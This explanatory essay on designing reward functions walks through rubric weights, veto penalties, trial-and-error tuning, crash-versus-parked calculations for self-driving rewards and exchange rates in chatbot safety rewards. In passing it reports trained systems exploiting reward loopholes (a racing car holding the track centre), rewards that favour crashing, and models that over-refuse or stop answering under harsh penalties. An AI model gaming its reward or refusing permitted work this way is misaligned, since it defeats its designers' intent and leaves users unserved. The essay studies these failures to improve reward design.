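Yu and colleagues remove any criterion on which all the answers in a group get the same verdict, since it can't affect their advantages. They keep the remaining criteria that best separate the answers, and the grader model assigns those criteria new weights that add up to 1.

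Removing a criterion on which every answer scores the same has no effect by itself, but raising the weights of the remaining criteria does. Suppose a rubric gives 0.6 to a warning about bleeding, 0.2 to tone and 0.2 to layout. If all eight answers contain the warning, the code drops that criterion, and tone and layout might get 0.5 each. They then count two and a half times as much as before relative to correctness, which has a separate reward.

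When the same question comes up again, Yu and colleagues start from the criteria that survived, so the warning returns only if the grader model proposes it again. If a model includes the warning in 95% of its answers, there is about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that all eight answers will include it and the criterion will be dropped at its first test, even though one answer in twenty still lacks the warning. A criterion that the model meets only 5% of the time is equally likely to be dropped because all eight answers fail it. This could remove the criterion for a rare but important fact that the model most needs to learn.

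The method beat many other open models on three tests of reasoning about sound. Dropping an old criterion may do little harm in that field, but in medicine a developer would have good reason to keep some criteria permanently, even if they don't affect most training steps.

Whole questions can disappear in the same way. Tian and colleagues discarded every question that their starting model answered correctly in eight out of eight attempts. This saves computing power, but a model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting it right in all eight attempts, so the starting model probably still got some of the discarded questions wrong occasionally.

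### Penalties that other credit cannot offset

Suppose a rubric subtracts 1 point for a violation and adds 0.5 for each other criterion an answer meets. An answer that commits the violation and meets two criteria scores 0, the same as an empty answer. If it meets three, it scores 0.5, more than the empty answer. A veto prevents this by cancelling all other credit.

Tian and colleagues use a veto in V-Rubrics. A language model writes criteria for each question and gives the useful ones weights from 1 to 5. It also lists "pitfalls", common mistakes or invented details that an answer should avoid, with weights of −1 or −2. Half the reward is for a correct final answer and half is for the share of positive points earned, but a confirmed pitfall cancels both. The negative weights are therefore misleading, because someone reading the rubric would think that a pitfall matters less than an essential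 criterion worth 5, when in training it outweighs everything else.

The table compares the veto with ordinary subtraction for a hypothetical question about a chart. The positive criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and inventing a figure is a pitfall worth −2.

| Answer | Reward with subtraction | Reward with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, meets every criterion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, meets every criterion, but invents a figure | 0.90 | 0 |
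| Wrong, meets only the 3-point criterion | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With the veto, the second answer ranks below the third. The veto is right if the invented figure could mislead an investor, but too harsh if the figure is a harmless slip in a caption.

A large enough penalty can work like a veto. If the rubric offers 10 points, no answer can make up for a deduction of 11. But if someone later adds criteria worth 5 points, the penalty has to be raised to keep its effect, while a veto needs no adjustment. If the code allows negative scores, the penalty has the advantage that each further violation lowers the reward again, whereas under a veto an answer that breaks five rules gets the same reward as one that breaks a single rule.

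### When the grader raises a false alarm

A veto makes the grader's mistakes much more harmful. Suppose a question has three pitfalls and the grader wrongly reports each one 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 5.9% of faultless answers will lose all their credit. If each reported pitfall only subtracted a penalty, those answers would typically lose a tenth of their reward.

Under group-relative scoring, a veto sometimes has the same effect as a small penalty. If seven perfect answers score 1 and the grader wrongly flags an eighth, dividing by the standard deviation again cancels the size of the gap, so the flagged answer gets the same advantage whether the flag lowers its score to 0.9 or to 0. The veto does more harm in mixed groups, where it can push a good answer below bad ones.

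V-Rubrics may veto correct answers because its grader is not given the image. The grader reads the answer and the text of the criterion, so if the model that wrote the criterion misread a chart, the grader may veto an answer based on a correct reading. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes can pass directly into the reward. They limit one risk by not applying the veto when the grader's verdict on a pitfall is missing. Adding rubrics raised their model's average score on four general and academic benchmarks from 66.25 to about 68, but they ran no comparison with the veto switched off, so we don't know whether the veto helped or hurt.

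Whether a veto is worth its false alarms depends on the harm it prevents and on how reliably a grader can detect the violation. On answers that Mu and colleagues labelled by hand, their largest grader correctly judged whether an answer contained disallowed content about 97% of the time, and whether it criticised the user about 91% of the time. Bomb-making instructions are a much better candidate for a veto than a judgmental tone, because they are more dangerous and the grader detects them more reliably.

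An average error rate can hide the fact that errors affect some groups more than others. If a developer used a veto based on one of the guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues tested, harmless answers about transgender people could lose all credit more often than similar answers about other people. Training would then teach the model to avoid the subject, even though the reward function contained no rule about it.

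## How engineers arrive at the numbers

Engineers often find the numbers in a reward function by trial and error. They write a first version, train a system on it, watch what it does, then change a number and train again until the behaviour satisfies them. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the previous year. Twenty-two had used trial and error on their most recent one.

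The practitioners could give more than one answer about how they wrote the first version of their reward function. Fifteen relied on intuition about how the system would learn, fifteen started from a reward function someone else had written, and only ten started by specifying a performance objective. To judge the results, most watched the trained system or plotted its performance. Just two used the reward function to score examples of behaviour, which is the most direct way to find out which behaviour it rewards.

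*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports the same habit among researchers who train self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by hand until the car drove satisfactorily. Both samples are small and come mostly from robotics, games and driving, so they don't show how common the habit is among companies that train chatbots.

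Trial and error can settle a question of value without anyone considering it. Suppose the engineer of the medicines chatbot trains it with weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for readability, reads twenty answers and finds them too dense. The engineer changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, then to 0.5 and 0.5, and finally to 0.4 and 0.6, which makes the answers readable. Each change is small and fixes a visible problem. But with the final weights, a readable but inaccurate answer can outscore an accurate but dense one, which was impossible at the start. A pharmacist reading the same twenty answers might have kept the original weights.

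### A simple task that experts got wrong

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards. Each had an hour to train an agent on a small grid, with a bonus for the best results. Most participants were graduate students and seven were advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it.

The grid has food in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance on each step of becoming thirsty again. The goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table compares a reward that directly encodes the goal with two that participants submitted.

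| State | Goal | Participant 1 | Participant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best policy under this reward | Drink when thirsty, otherwise eat | Keep drinking forever | Stay hungry but not thirsty, if food and water are in opposite corners |

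All the available algorithms could learn from the first reward, which was given only for not being hungry, but 97% of the participants added shaping rewards, such as one for not being thirsty. Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, because in at least one arrangement of food and water, the policy that maximized it did worse than the intended one.

Many of these mistakes appeared only in the harder arrangements. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. The software placed the food and water at random for each training run, so a participant could watch an agent do well and then submit a reward that would fail in other arrangements. Similarly, an engineer who reads a chatbot's answers to common questions may never see how the reward affects its answers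 about rare drugs.

The participants had only an hour, and a professional team would have colleagues to check its work. The first 12 participants also had a larger grid, which Booth and colleagues shrank after seeing people struggle. But 8 of the 18 rewards for the smaller grid failed too. The task was also much easier than designing a reward for a chatbot, since it had an agreed goal and only four numbers to choose.

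### Scoring steps one at a time

Booth and colleagues asked the participants to think aloud and looked for patterns in what they said. Most (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good it was to be in each state. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. But a training algorithm looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward over time, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up.

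A rough calculation shows how the first participant's reward goes wrong. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller grid. On a fairly lucky trip, the agent walks nine steps to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, then walks nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty.

| Behaviour over 28 steps | Participant's reward | Goal reward |
|---|---|---|
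| Trip to the food and back | 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 | 10 |
| Staying at the water | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 | 0 |

Each of the four numbers looks sensible alone, yet together they pay the agent more than twice as much for never eating.

Booth and colleagues conclude that this habit of judging one state at a time was the main cause of the invalid rewards. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, but the evidence comes from participants' comments. A stronger test would be to teach half the participants to think about total reward and check whether they made fewer mistakes than the other half.

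This problem can affect an agent that earns reward at every step of a long task, but not a chatbot that gets one score for a whole answer, because the chatbot has no step rewards to add up. Rubrics carry a related risk because the code adds points across criteria. A person may judge each criterion's points reasonable without noticing that the total favours long, padded answers, as happened when Ryu and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics.

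### Numbers that suit one algorithm

Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to compare participants' final choices with the rewards they had rejected. The comparison covered the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easiest arrangement. Fifteen of them (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of the algorithms. One participant's rejected reward kept the agent from being hungry for about 138,000 of a million training steps, compared with about 1,000 for the final choice.

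Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the participants had fitted the reward to their own algorithm or settings. The 68% is a generous estimate because a rejected reward had to win with only one of the three algorithms to count as overfitting. The test also left out the algorithm and settings the participant had chosen, and the final reward may have worked well with those. On a stricter measure, which averages results across all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted.

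Booth and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a larger experiment without participants. They trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and varied the discount factor, a setting that reduces the value of later rewards. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, but about 11% with 0.8. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task under each setting. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, gave a correlation of 0.11.

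Copying a reward from another project is risky, even when both projects have the same goal. The first engineer may have chosen a weight because it produced good behaviour with one algorithm, and the same weight may produce different behaviour with the second engineer's algorithm. A reviewer could not tell this from the number alone. For example, an algorithm that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards can cancel the size of a −9 penalty for a wrong answer.

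The discount factor usually appears among the technical settings, but it too can involve a value judgment. It affects how quickly the system learns and also which behaviour is best, because a low value makes the system give up later benefits for immediate ones. Designers who disagree about how much later outcomes matter have reason to set it differently.

### Does tuning only speed up learning?

An engineer might defend trial and error by saying that the outcome reward defines the goal and the shaping rewards only help the system reach it sooner. Adjusting a shaping reward would then be like adjusting the learning rate, and people with different values would have no reason to disagree about it.

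This defence works for some shaping rewards. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The engineer gives every state a number, Φ, and the system earns

shaping reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Take γ as 1 for simplicity, and suppose Φ is 0.3 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. The agent gains 0.3 when it quenches its thirst and loses 0.3 when it becomes thirsty again. It gets nothing for staying at the water, so the bonus can encourage it to drink without paying it to stay. By contrast, the participant who gave 0.3 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty was offering up to 60 points over 200 steps.

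The participants' results are strong evidence that the defence doesn't describe what engineers usually do. Nearly all of them added shaping rewards they didn't need, and more than half ended up with a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the system can reach, so an engineer watching early progress might think it had helped. Their example is a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

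When a language model gets one score per answer, no later penalty cancels a bonus, so a bonus for format or length changes which answers training favours for as long as it stays in the reward. This does little harm if the model can earn the bonus without giving up anything else, as with the markers around DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. But DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language was an outcome reward, because it was meant to make the reasoning readable rather than to speed up learning.

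An engineer who believes that a reward term only speeds up learning could test this by removing it later in training. If the system keeps improving at the real task, the term is no longer needed for learning. If the engineer wants it back because the answers have become harder to read, the term was also rewarding readability, a separate goal.

Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. Engineers may tune a shaping reward defined separately from the outcome reward. They may also change the outcome reward if watching the system has changed their understanding of the goal. The engineer who finds the chatbot's answers too dense may have learned something about what patients need. But that is a new judgment about the goal, so it deserves the same review as the original one.

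Booth and colleagues similarly recommend writing the reward function twice, once to define the task and once to help the algorithm learn. The engineer could then adjust the second version freely and judge the results by the first. This is good advice for the grid, where everyone agrees that the agent should eat as much as possible. It is harder to follow for the medicines chatbot, because people have not agreed on a formula for a good adviser, and engineers may discover what they want only when they see answers they dislike.

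### One speed limit, 52 programs

Even when no model is being trained, programmers who code the same rule can produce very different results. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote code to enforce speed limits. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programmers worked separately, using the same record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute. Their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

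The programmers had exact data on the car's speed and the speed limit. They still had to decide whether to tolerate small excesses and whether to count several readings in a row as one offence or many. Suppose a sensor records the speed once a second, and a driver drives at 57 miles per hour in a 55 zone for ten minutes. A program that issues a ticket for every reading over the limit issues 600 tickets. One that treats the ten minutes as a single offence issues one ticket, and one that allows an extra 5 miles per hour issues none.

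A police officer can make these decisions at the roadside, after seeing what happened. During the recorded commute, hills pushed the car over the limit even though its cruise control was set correctly, and an officer might well let that go. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that code requires people to make all such decisions in advance. Automating enforcement therefore moves discretion from the officer to the programmer, who must use it before knowing anything about the driver.

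According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all but one of the programmers said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. The other said she would if she could add a secret exemption for herself. Their code evidently didn't express how they thought a speed limit should work in practice. The researchers cautioned against outsourcing the coding of laws to third parties, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide seemingly minor details.

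The results varied partly because the instructions differed. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the researchers divided the programmers into three groups. They told one group to implement "the letter of the law", and also prepared a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The programmers were third-year students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks. Professionals with legal advice and a common specification would probably have disagreed less.

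The experiment also can't show how such differences would affect a trained system. A ticketing program applies its rule directly, whereas a reward acts through training, which can cancel or magnify a difference. For example, the choice between ticketing every reading and ticketing each continuous stretch could matter a great deal in training a self-driving car. With a penalty for every reading, the total grows the longer the car speeds, but with a single penalty for the whole stretch, a car that has started speeding gets no further penalty for continuing.

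### When a contractor or a language model writes the reward

The person who chooses the numbers may not work for the developer. A developer can buy a training environment (a set of simulated tasks with code that scores them) from an outside firm. If the contract asks for an environment that "penalises unsafe advice", someone at the firm still has to decide whether to deduct 1 point or 10 for a missing warning. The developer may then treat that number as part of the product, while the firm assumes the developer approved it.

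Outsourcing could also make judgments easier to attribute. A developer's own engineer can adjust a weight without telling anyone, but an outside firm needs written instructions, and the developer has to accept the finished work. If the contract requires the firm to list every weight and threshold, and a named person at the developer to approve each one, the record of who made each judgment could be better than for a reward function written in-house. A contract that covers only the number of tasks and the delivery date would leave the judgments to the firm's programmers.

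Language models already write parts of many rewards. Gunjal and colleagues set the points for each label in their roughly 40,000 rubrics, but a model decided whether a particular warning was essential or optional. That decision may matter more to a patient than the points do. Tian and colleagues let a model choose the weight of each criterion as well.

A model's choice of number can be easier to trace than an engineer's. The developer can save the prompt, the model version and every answer, whereas an engineer may not remember why a weight went from 0.3 to 0.4. It is much harder, though, to find a person who considered the reasons for the model's choice. The model can produce a justification on request, but that justification may not describe how it arrived at the number. The developer is still responsible, because they chose the model, wrote its instructions and used the results.

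Few developers will check every choice at this scale. If each of 40,000 rubrics has seven criteria, there are 280,000 labels, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 800 hours. Reviewing a random sample would find common mistakes, such as habitually treating warnings as optional, but could easily miss one that affects only a handful of questions about one dangerous drug.

Some researchers automate the trial and error with a program that searches for a reward function. The program needs a measure of success to compare candidates, so someone has to write down a standard that an engineer working by hand might never state. Reviewers can then question that standard. But an average benchmark score would be a poor choice, because it can hide rare but serious mistakes.

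## Tests that reveal the trade-offs in a reward function

An engineer can test a reward function before training by describing a few outcomes and calculating each one's score. If a bad outcome scores higher than a good one, training will probably push the system toward the bad one. Even if the scores are in the right order, the differences between them determine how much risk of the bad outcome is worth taking. In 2021 Knox and colleagues published eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of which they examined in detail.

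| Check | Warning sign | Finding or example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of acting, not for a result | Clear cases in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | A worse outcome scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Indifference point | The reward favours taking more risk than people would accept | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | A trained system keeps earning reward for unwanted behaviour | A racing car that stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line |
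| Missing terms | A result people care about has no effect on the score | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same result | A collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Trial and error | Engineers tuned the numbers until they liked the behaviour | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

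Knox and colleagues treat the top four rows as faults in the reward and the bottom four as reasons to look more closely.

### A crash that outscores a parked car

To check a reward function's preference order, an engineer needs two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could make the comparison for nine reward functions, and seven of them scored the drive that crashed higher.

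The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress. It subtracts collision damage, measured from 0 to 1, multiplied by 0.00002, so wrecking the car lowers the score by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a 1 km route, Knox and colleagues calculate a score of 501 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Another reward, from 2018, gives the car points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second and deducts 100 for hitting a vehicle. At 60 km/h, the car makes up that deduction in less than 0.2 seconds.

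One of the seven reward functions was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody. Knox and colleagues had to assume details for several others, such as the length of the route. But most of the gaps are so wide that other reasonable assumptions would be unlikely to reverse the order.

A penalty for standing still can cause the same fault. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a car stuck behind an obstacle may lose more reward by waiting than by driving into it. One of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined subtracts 0.1 points for each tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so waiting ten seconds loses as many points as crashing.

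The check can also expose less obvious faults. Suppose the reward is proportional to the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would rather use the taxi that sometimes cancels, as would most people, because it doesn't leave passengers stranded partway.

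### How many crashes a reward allows

A reward that ranks a crash below staying parked can still favour reckless driving. To find out how much risk it allows, Knox and colleagues calculate the indifference point, the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward:

score of parked = p × score of success + (1 − p) × score of crash

Solving for p gives

p = (score of parked − score of crash) / (score of success − score of crash)

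Suppose a successful trip scores +100, staying parked 0 and a crash −1,000. Then p is 1,000/1,100, or 10/11, and driving has the higher expected reward as long as the car completes more than ten trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, ten successful trips and one crash cover 105 km. In general,

distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The table shows how the crash penalty affects the result when a successful 10 km trip scores +100.

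| Score of a crash | Success probability at the indifference point | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 50% | 15 km |
| −1,000 | 90.9% | 105 km |
| −100,000 | 99.9% | 10,005 km |
| −10,000,000 | 99.999% | About 1 million km |

If trips are 10 km long and arriving earns +100, an engineer who wants no more than one crash per million kilometres needs a crash penalty of about 10 million, or 100,000 times the reward for arriving. Few people would guess a number that large, and a penalty of −1,000 looks severe next to +100. Trip length also matters, because on 1 km trips, +100 for arriving and −1,000 for crashing allow a crash every 10.5 km.

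A penalty for wrong answers determines how confident a model must be before answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". The same calculation applies to a driving reward, where leaving the car parked is the equivalent of "I don't know".

Only two of the nine driving rewards ranked the crash below staying parked. One was for crossing a junction, a path of about 20 metres. Its indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally, is one crash per 0.11 km. The other was for driving through a crowd, and its indifference point is one crash per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16–17 would crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards scored driving above staying parked at a crash rate 2,000 times that estimate.

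The comparison is a little unfair, because junctions and crowds are more dangerous than an average kilometre of road, and the estimate for drunk teenagers is rough. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a 2,000-fold difference.

### Can a penalty be too large to learn from?

A heavy crash penalty may stop a car from learning to drive at all. An untrained car crashes often, so it may score higher by staying parked. If it learns to do that, it gets no more driving practice. An engineer could use this to justify a small penalty.

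Knox and colleagues reply that the car can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or that engineers can start with a small penalty and openly raise it to its true value as the car improves. A penalty mild enough for a beginner will be too mild for a skilled driver, so it shouldn't define the task permanently. This seems right in principle, but they didn't test it, leaving it for future work. Bottman and Oblomkov's results with language models partly support both the objection and the reply, since their model stopped answering under a harsh penalty but kept improving under a milder one.

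The more recent *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked scores 0 and the only alternative to arriving is hitting a pedestrian, the indifference point is a 15/40, or 37.5%, chance of arriving. On those numbers alone, setting off scores higher even if the car hits someone on six trips out of ten. This doesn't show that the trained car is reckless, because the reward also has terms for speed and progress, and engineers can limit risk through a constraint outside the reward. But the reward gives the same −15 for leaving the road as for hitting a cyclist, and designers who think hitting a cyclist is worse would have reason to change that.

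*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, it gets −5 for that stretch instead of its progress reward. Crashing therefore scores below standing still, which normally earns about 0. If a good stretch earned 5 points, driving would match standing still on average when the car had a 50% chance of avoiding a crash. At 20 points, a 20% chance would be enough. These figures leave out the later reward that the car loses by crashing.

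Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every result in money to avoid choosing weights. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If a completed 10 km trip is worth $20, a reward in dollars would favour driving only if the car covered about 5.8 million km per fatal crash. That is far stricter than any of the published rewards, and the public can look up the source of the $11.6 million figure. The figure is still a value judgment, though, and passenger comfort has no official price.

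### Settings that change the result

These calculations use the reward as written, but some training algorithms clip every reward to a fixed range. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal. Clipping these rewards to between −1 and 1 changes the collision reward to −1 and lowers the indifference point from 99.9999% to 50%.

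Discounting can have a similar effect. Many driving systems act every tenth of a second and use a discount factor of 0.99. A penalty 23 seconds in the future then has about 10% of its written value, and one 69 seconds in the future has about 0.1%. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations because they consider it part of the learning method, not the goal. An engineer who wants to predict what a particular system will learn should run the calculation with and without discounting.

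### A score for agreement with people

A single pair of outcomes gives a pass or a fail. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a person's whole ranking of outcomes with the ranking a reward produces. If there are no ties, their score is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The score ranges from −1 to 1. In one example, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rank it below. The reward orders the other five pairs correctly, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

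In a test of the score, 11 practitioners chose between two rewards for the grid with food and water from Booth and colleagues' study. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it was more consistent than a real expert's would be. The score also counts every pair equally, so the 0.67 in the driving example doesn't show that the only pair in the wrong order is the one that would put a dangerous car on the road.

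### The same tests on a chatbot

Suppose the health service gives the medicines chatbot a new reward:

reward = 1.2 × safety + 2 × accuracy − 0.1 × length

Safety is 0 if the answer contains dangerous advice and 1 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of key facts the answer includes, and length is measured in hundreds of words. A one-line referral to a pharmacist is the equivalent of staying parked. For a question with ten key facts, four possible answers score as follows.

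| Answer | Safety points | Accuracy points | Length points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten facts, safe, 200 words | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 |
| All ten facts and a dangerous dose, 200 words | 0 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Referral to a pharmacist | 1.2 | 0 | About 0 | 1.2 |
| Four facts and a dangerous dose, 200 words | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The preference order is wrong because a thorough answer with a dangerous dose outscores the referral. The engineer could then calculate an indifference point for a hard question on which the chatbot will produce either the safe ten-fact answer or the dangerous four-fact one. This is the probability of a safe answer at which attempting the question and referring the user score the same on average. It is (1.2 − 0.6)/(3.0 − 0.6), or 25%, so attempting an answer scores higher on average even if almost three in four attempts end in dangerous advice.

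A veto that sets the reward of any dangerous answer to 0 would correct the order but raise the indifference point only to 40%. Without a veto, requiring 99% safety would take a safety weight of about 179 instead of 1.2.

The engineer can also divide one term's points by another's to find how much the first is worth in units of the second. A pharmacist who has never read any code can then say whether one piece of dangerous advice is only as bad as six missing facts. These rates apply to questions with ten key facts. With only four, each fact would be worth 0.5 points, and safe advice would be worth 2.4 facts.

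| Change to the answer | Points | In units of safety | In key facts | In words saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice removed | 1.2 | 1 | 6 | 1,200 |
| One more key fact | 0.2 | 1/6 | 1 | 200 |
| 100 words fewer | 0.1 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 100 |

### Exchange rates in published chatbot rewards

The same arithmetic can be applied to real chatbot rewards. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trains a model to look up safety rules before it answers. On harmful requests, a safe answer can earn 1.5 points and an unsafe one earns 0, and each fault in looking up the rules subtracts 0.4. Unless the code limits the number of faults counted, a safe answer with four faults scores −0.1, which is lower than the score for an unsafe answer with no faults.

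*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions when a request might be dangerous. Its reward adds weighted scores for safety, helpfulness and efficiency and subtracts a weighted score for over-refusal. When the weights for safety and over-refusal were nearly equal, the model swung between refusing too much and giving unsafe answers, so the researchers made the safety weight much larger. They also found that the efficiency terms in earlier systems discouraged clarifying questions in the cases that most needed them.

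A calculation before training could have revealed that second problem. If the model may ask up to K questions and efficiency has weight e, each extra question lowers the reward by e/(K − 1). If safety has weight s and we ignore helpfulness, another question increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a safe answer by more than e/(s(K − 1)). For example, if e is 0.6, s is 1 and K is 4, the question has to raise that chance by more than 20 percentage points.

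Some rewards have no fixed exchange rate. Yuan and colleagues describe a formula that multiplies safety by helpfulness. With this formula, raising safety by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward of an answer with a helpfulness of 0.9, but only 0.02 if the helpfulness is 0.2. The engineer would need to work out the exchange rate for several typical answers.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

These tests show what the engineer wrote, which may not be what the engineer meant. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as evidence of the designer's intentions in the environments where it was developed and tested. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers it to travel on dirt rather than grass. She tests the reward on maps with dirt and grass but doesn't consider that the robot might encounter lava. If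 the robot optimizes her reward as written, it may drive through the lava.

Every possible weight for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so the weight she wrote is no evidence about whether she minds lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this idea as a probability:

probability of writing this reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the tests)

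A higher β means assuming a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one Alice wrote. The robot samples these possible rewards and picks the route with the best worst-case result across the sample.

In simulated grids, this method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain. It was less successful when the reward depended on a program trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets, because the program sometimes classified lava as a target. A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold. The experiments used simulated designers and rewards that were simple weighted sums, and the calculation would require a great deal of computing power for a large system.

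A reviewer can use the idea without the algorithm by asking, for each number, whether changing it would have changed any test result. Suppose the reward function has no term for advising a patient to see a doctor, and none of the chatbot's test questions came from someone who urgently needed to see one. The reviewer then can't infer anything about the health service's priorities from the missing term, and someone still has to decide how much to reward that advice.

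### Finding revealing test cases

Alice would have corrected her reward if someone had shown her a map with lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a tool that looks for situations like this. The tool keeps a range of weights the designer might want and searches for the situation where the designer's response would narrow that range most. The designer revises the reward to handle the new situation, and the tool searches again.

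The researchers asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards for a simulated car merging into another lane. Rewards designed with the tool led to fewer faults, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards designed using random situations or the most crowded ones. Some of the most revealing cases looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars where the current reward made the car crash. In other cases, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the seven rules used to count faults, so an automatic search for rule-breaking would have missed them. All the experts came from the researchers' institution, and the tool needs a simulator that can produce the important situations.

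For a chatbot, the most useful test cases are pairs of answers that plausible weights would rank differently. Suppose the engineer can't decide between a safety weight of 1.2 and one of 3. An answer with all ten facts and a dangerous dose scores 1.8 under both weights. A safe answer of the same length with three facts scores 1.6 under the lower weight and 3.4 under the higher one. Showing a pharmacist this pair would help the engineer choose a weight more than showing them twenty routine answers would.

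### Working from preferences to weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) describes a way to derive weights from stated objectives, rather than test weights that an engineer has already chosen. The designer starts with a list of objectives and asks why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", for example, both turn out to be about saving time, which a program can measure in seconds. The designer then removes measurements that are redundant because of cause and effect, and sets the weights by asking people "would you rather" questions about hypothetical outcomes.

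Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose a pharmacist thinks one more key fact is worth between 0 and 400 extra words. If they would accept 200 extra words for it, the range shrinks to 200–400. If they would then refuse 300, it shrinks to 200–300. After five such questions, the range is 12.5 words wide. With several weights, the method chooses each question so that either answer rules out a large share of the remaining combinations.

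This makes the trade-offs explicit, but it relies on people answering consistently and on their preferences fitting a weighted sum. Someone who would never accept a dangerous dose, however many facts came with it, can't give a finite exchange rate between the two. The choice of measurements also needs review. Shi and Knox's example measures collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, but a car that knocks down a cyclist may hardly slow down. They report no experiments.

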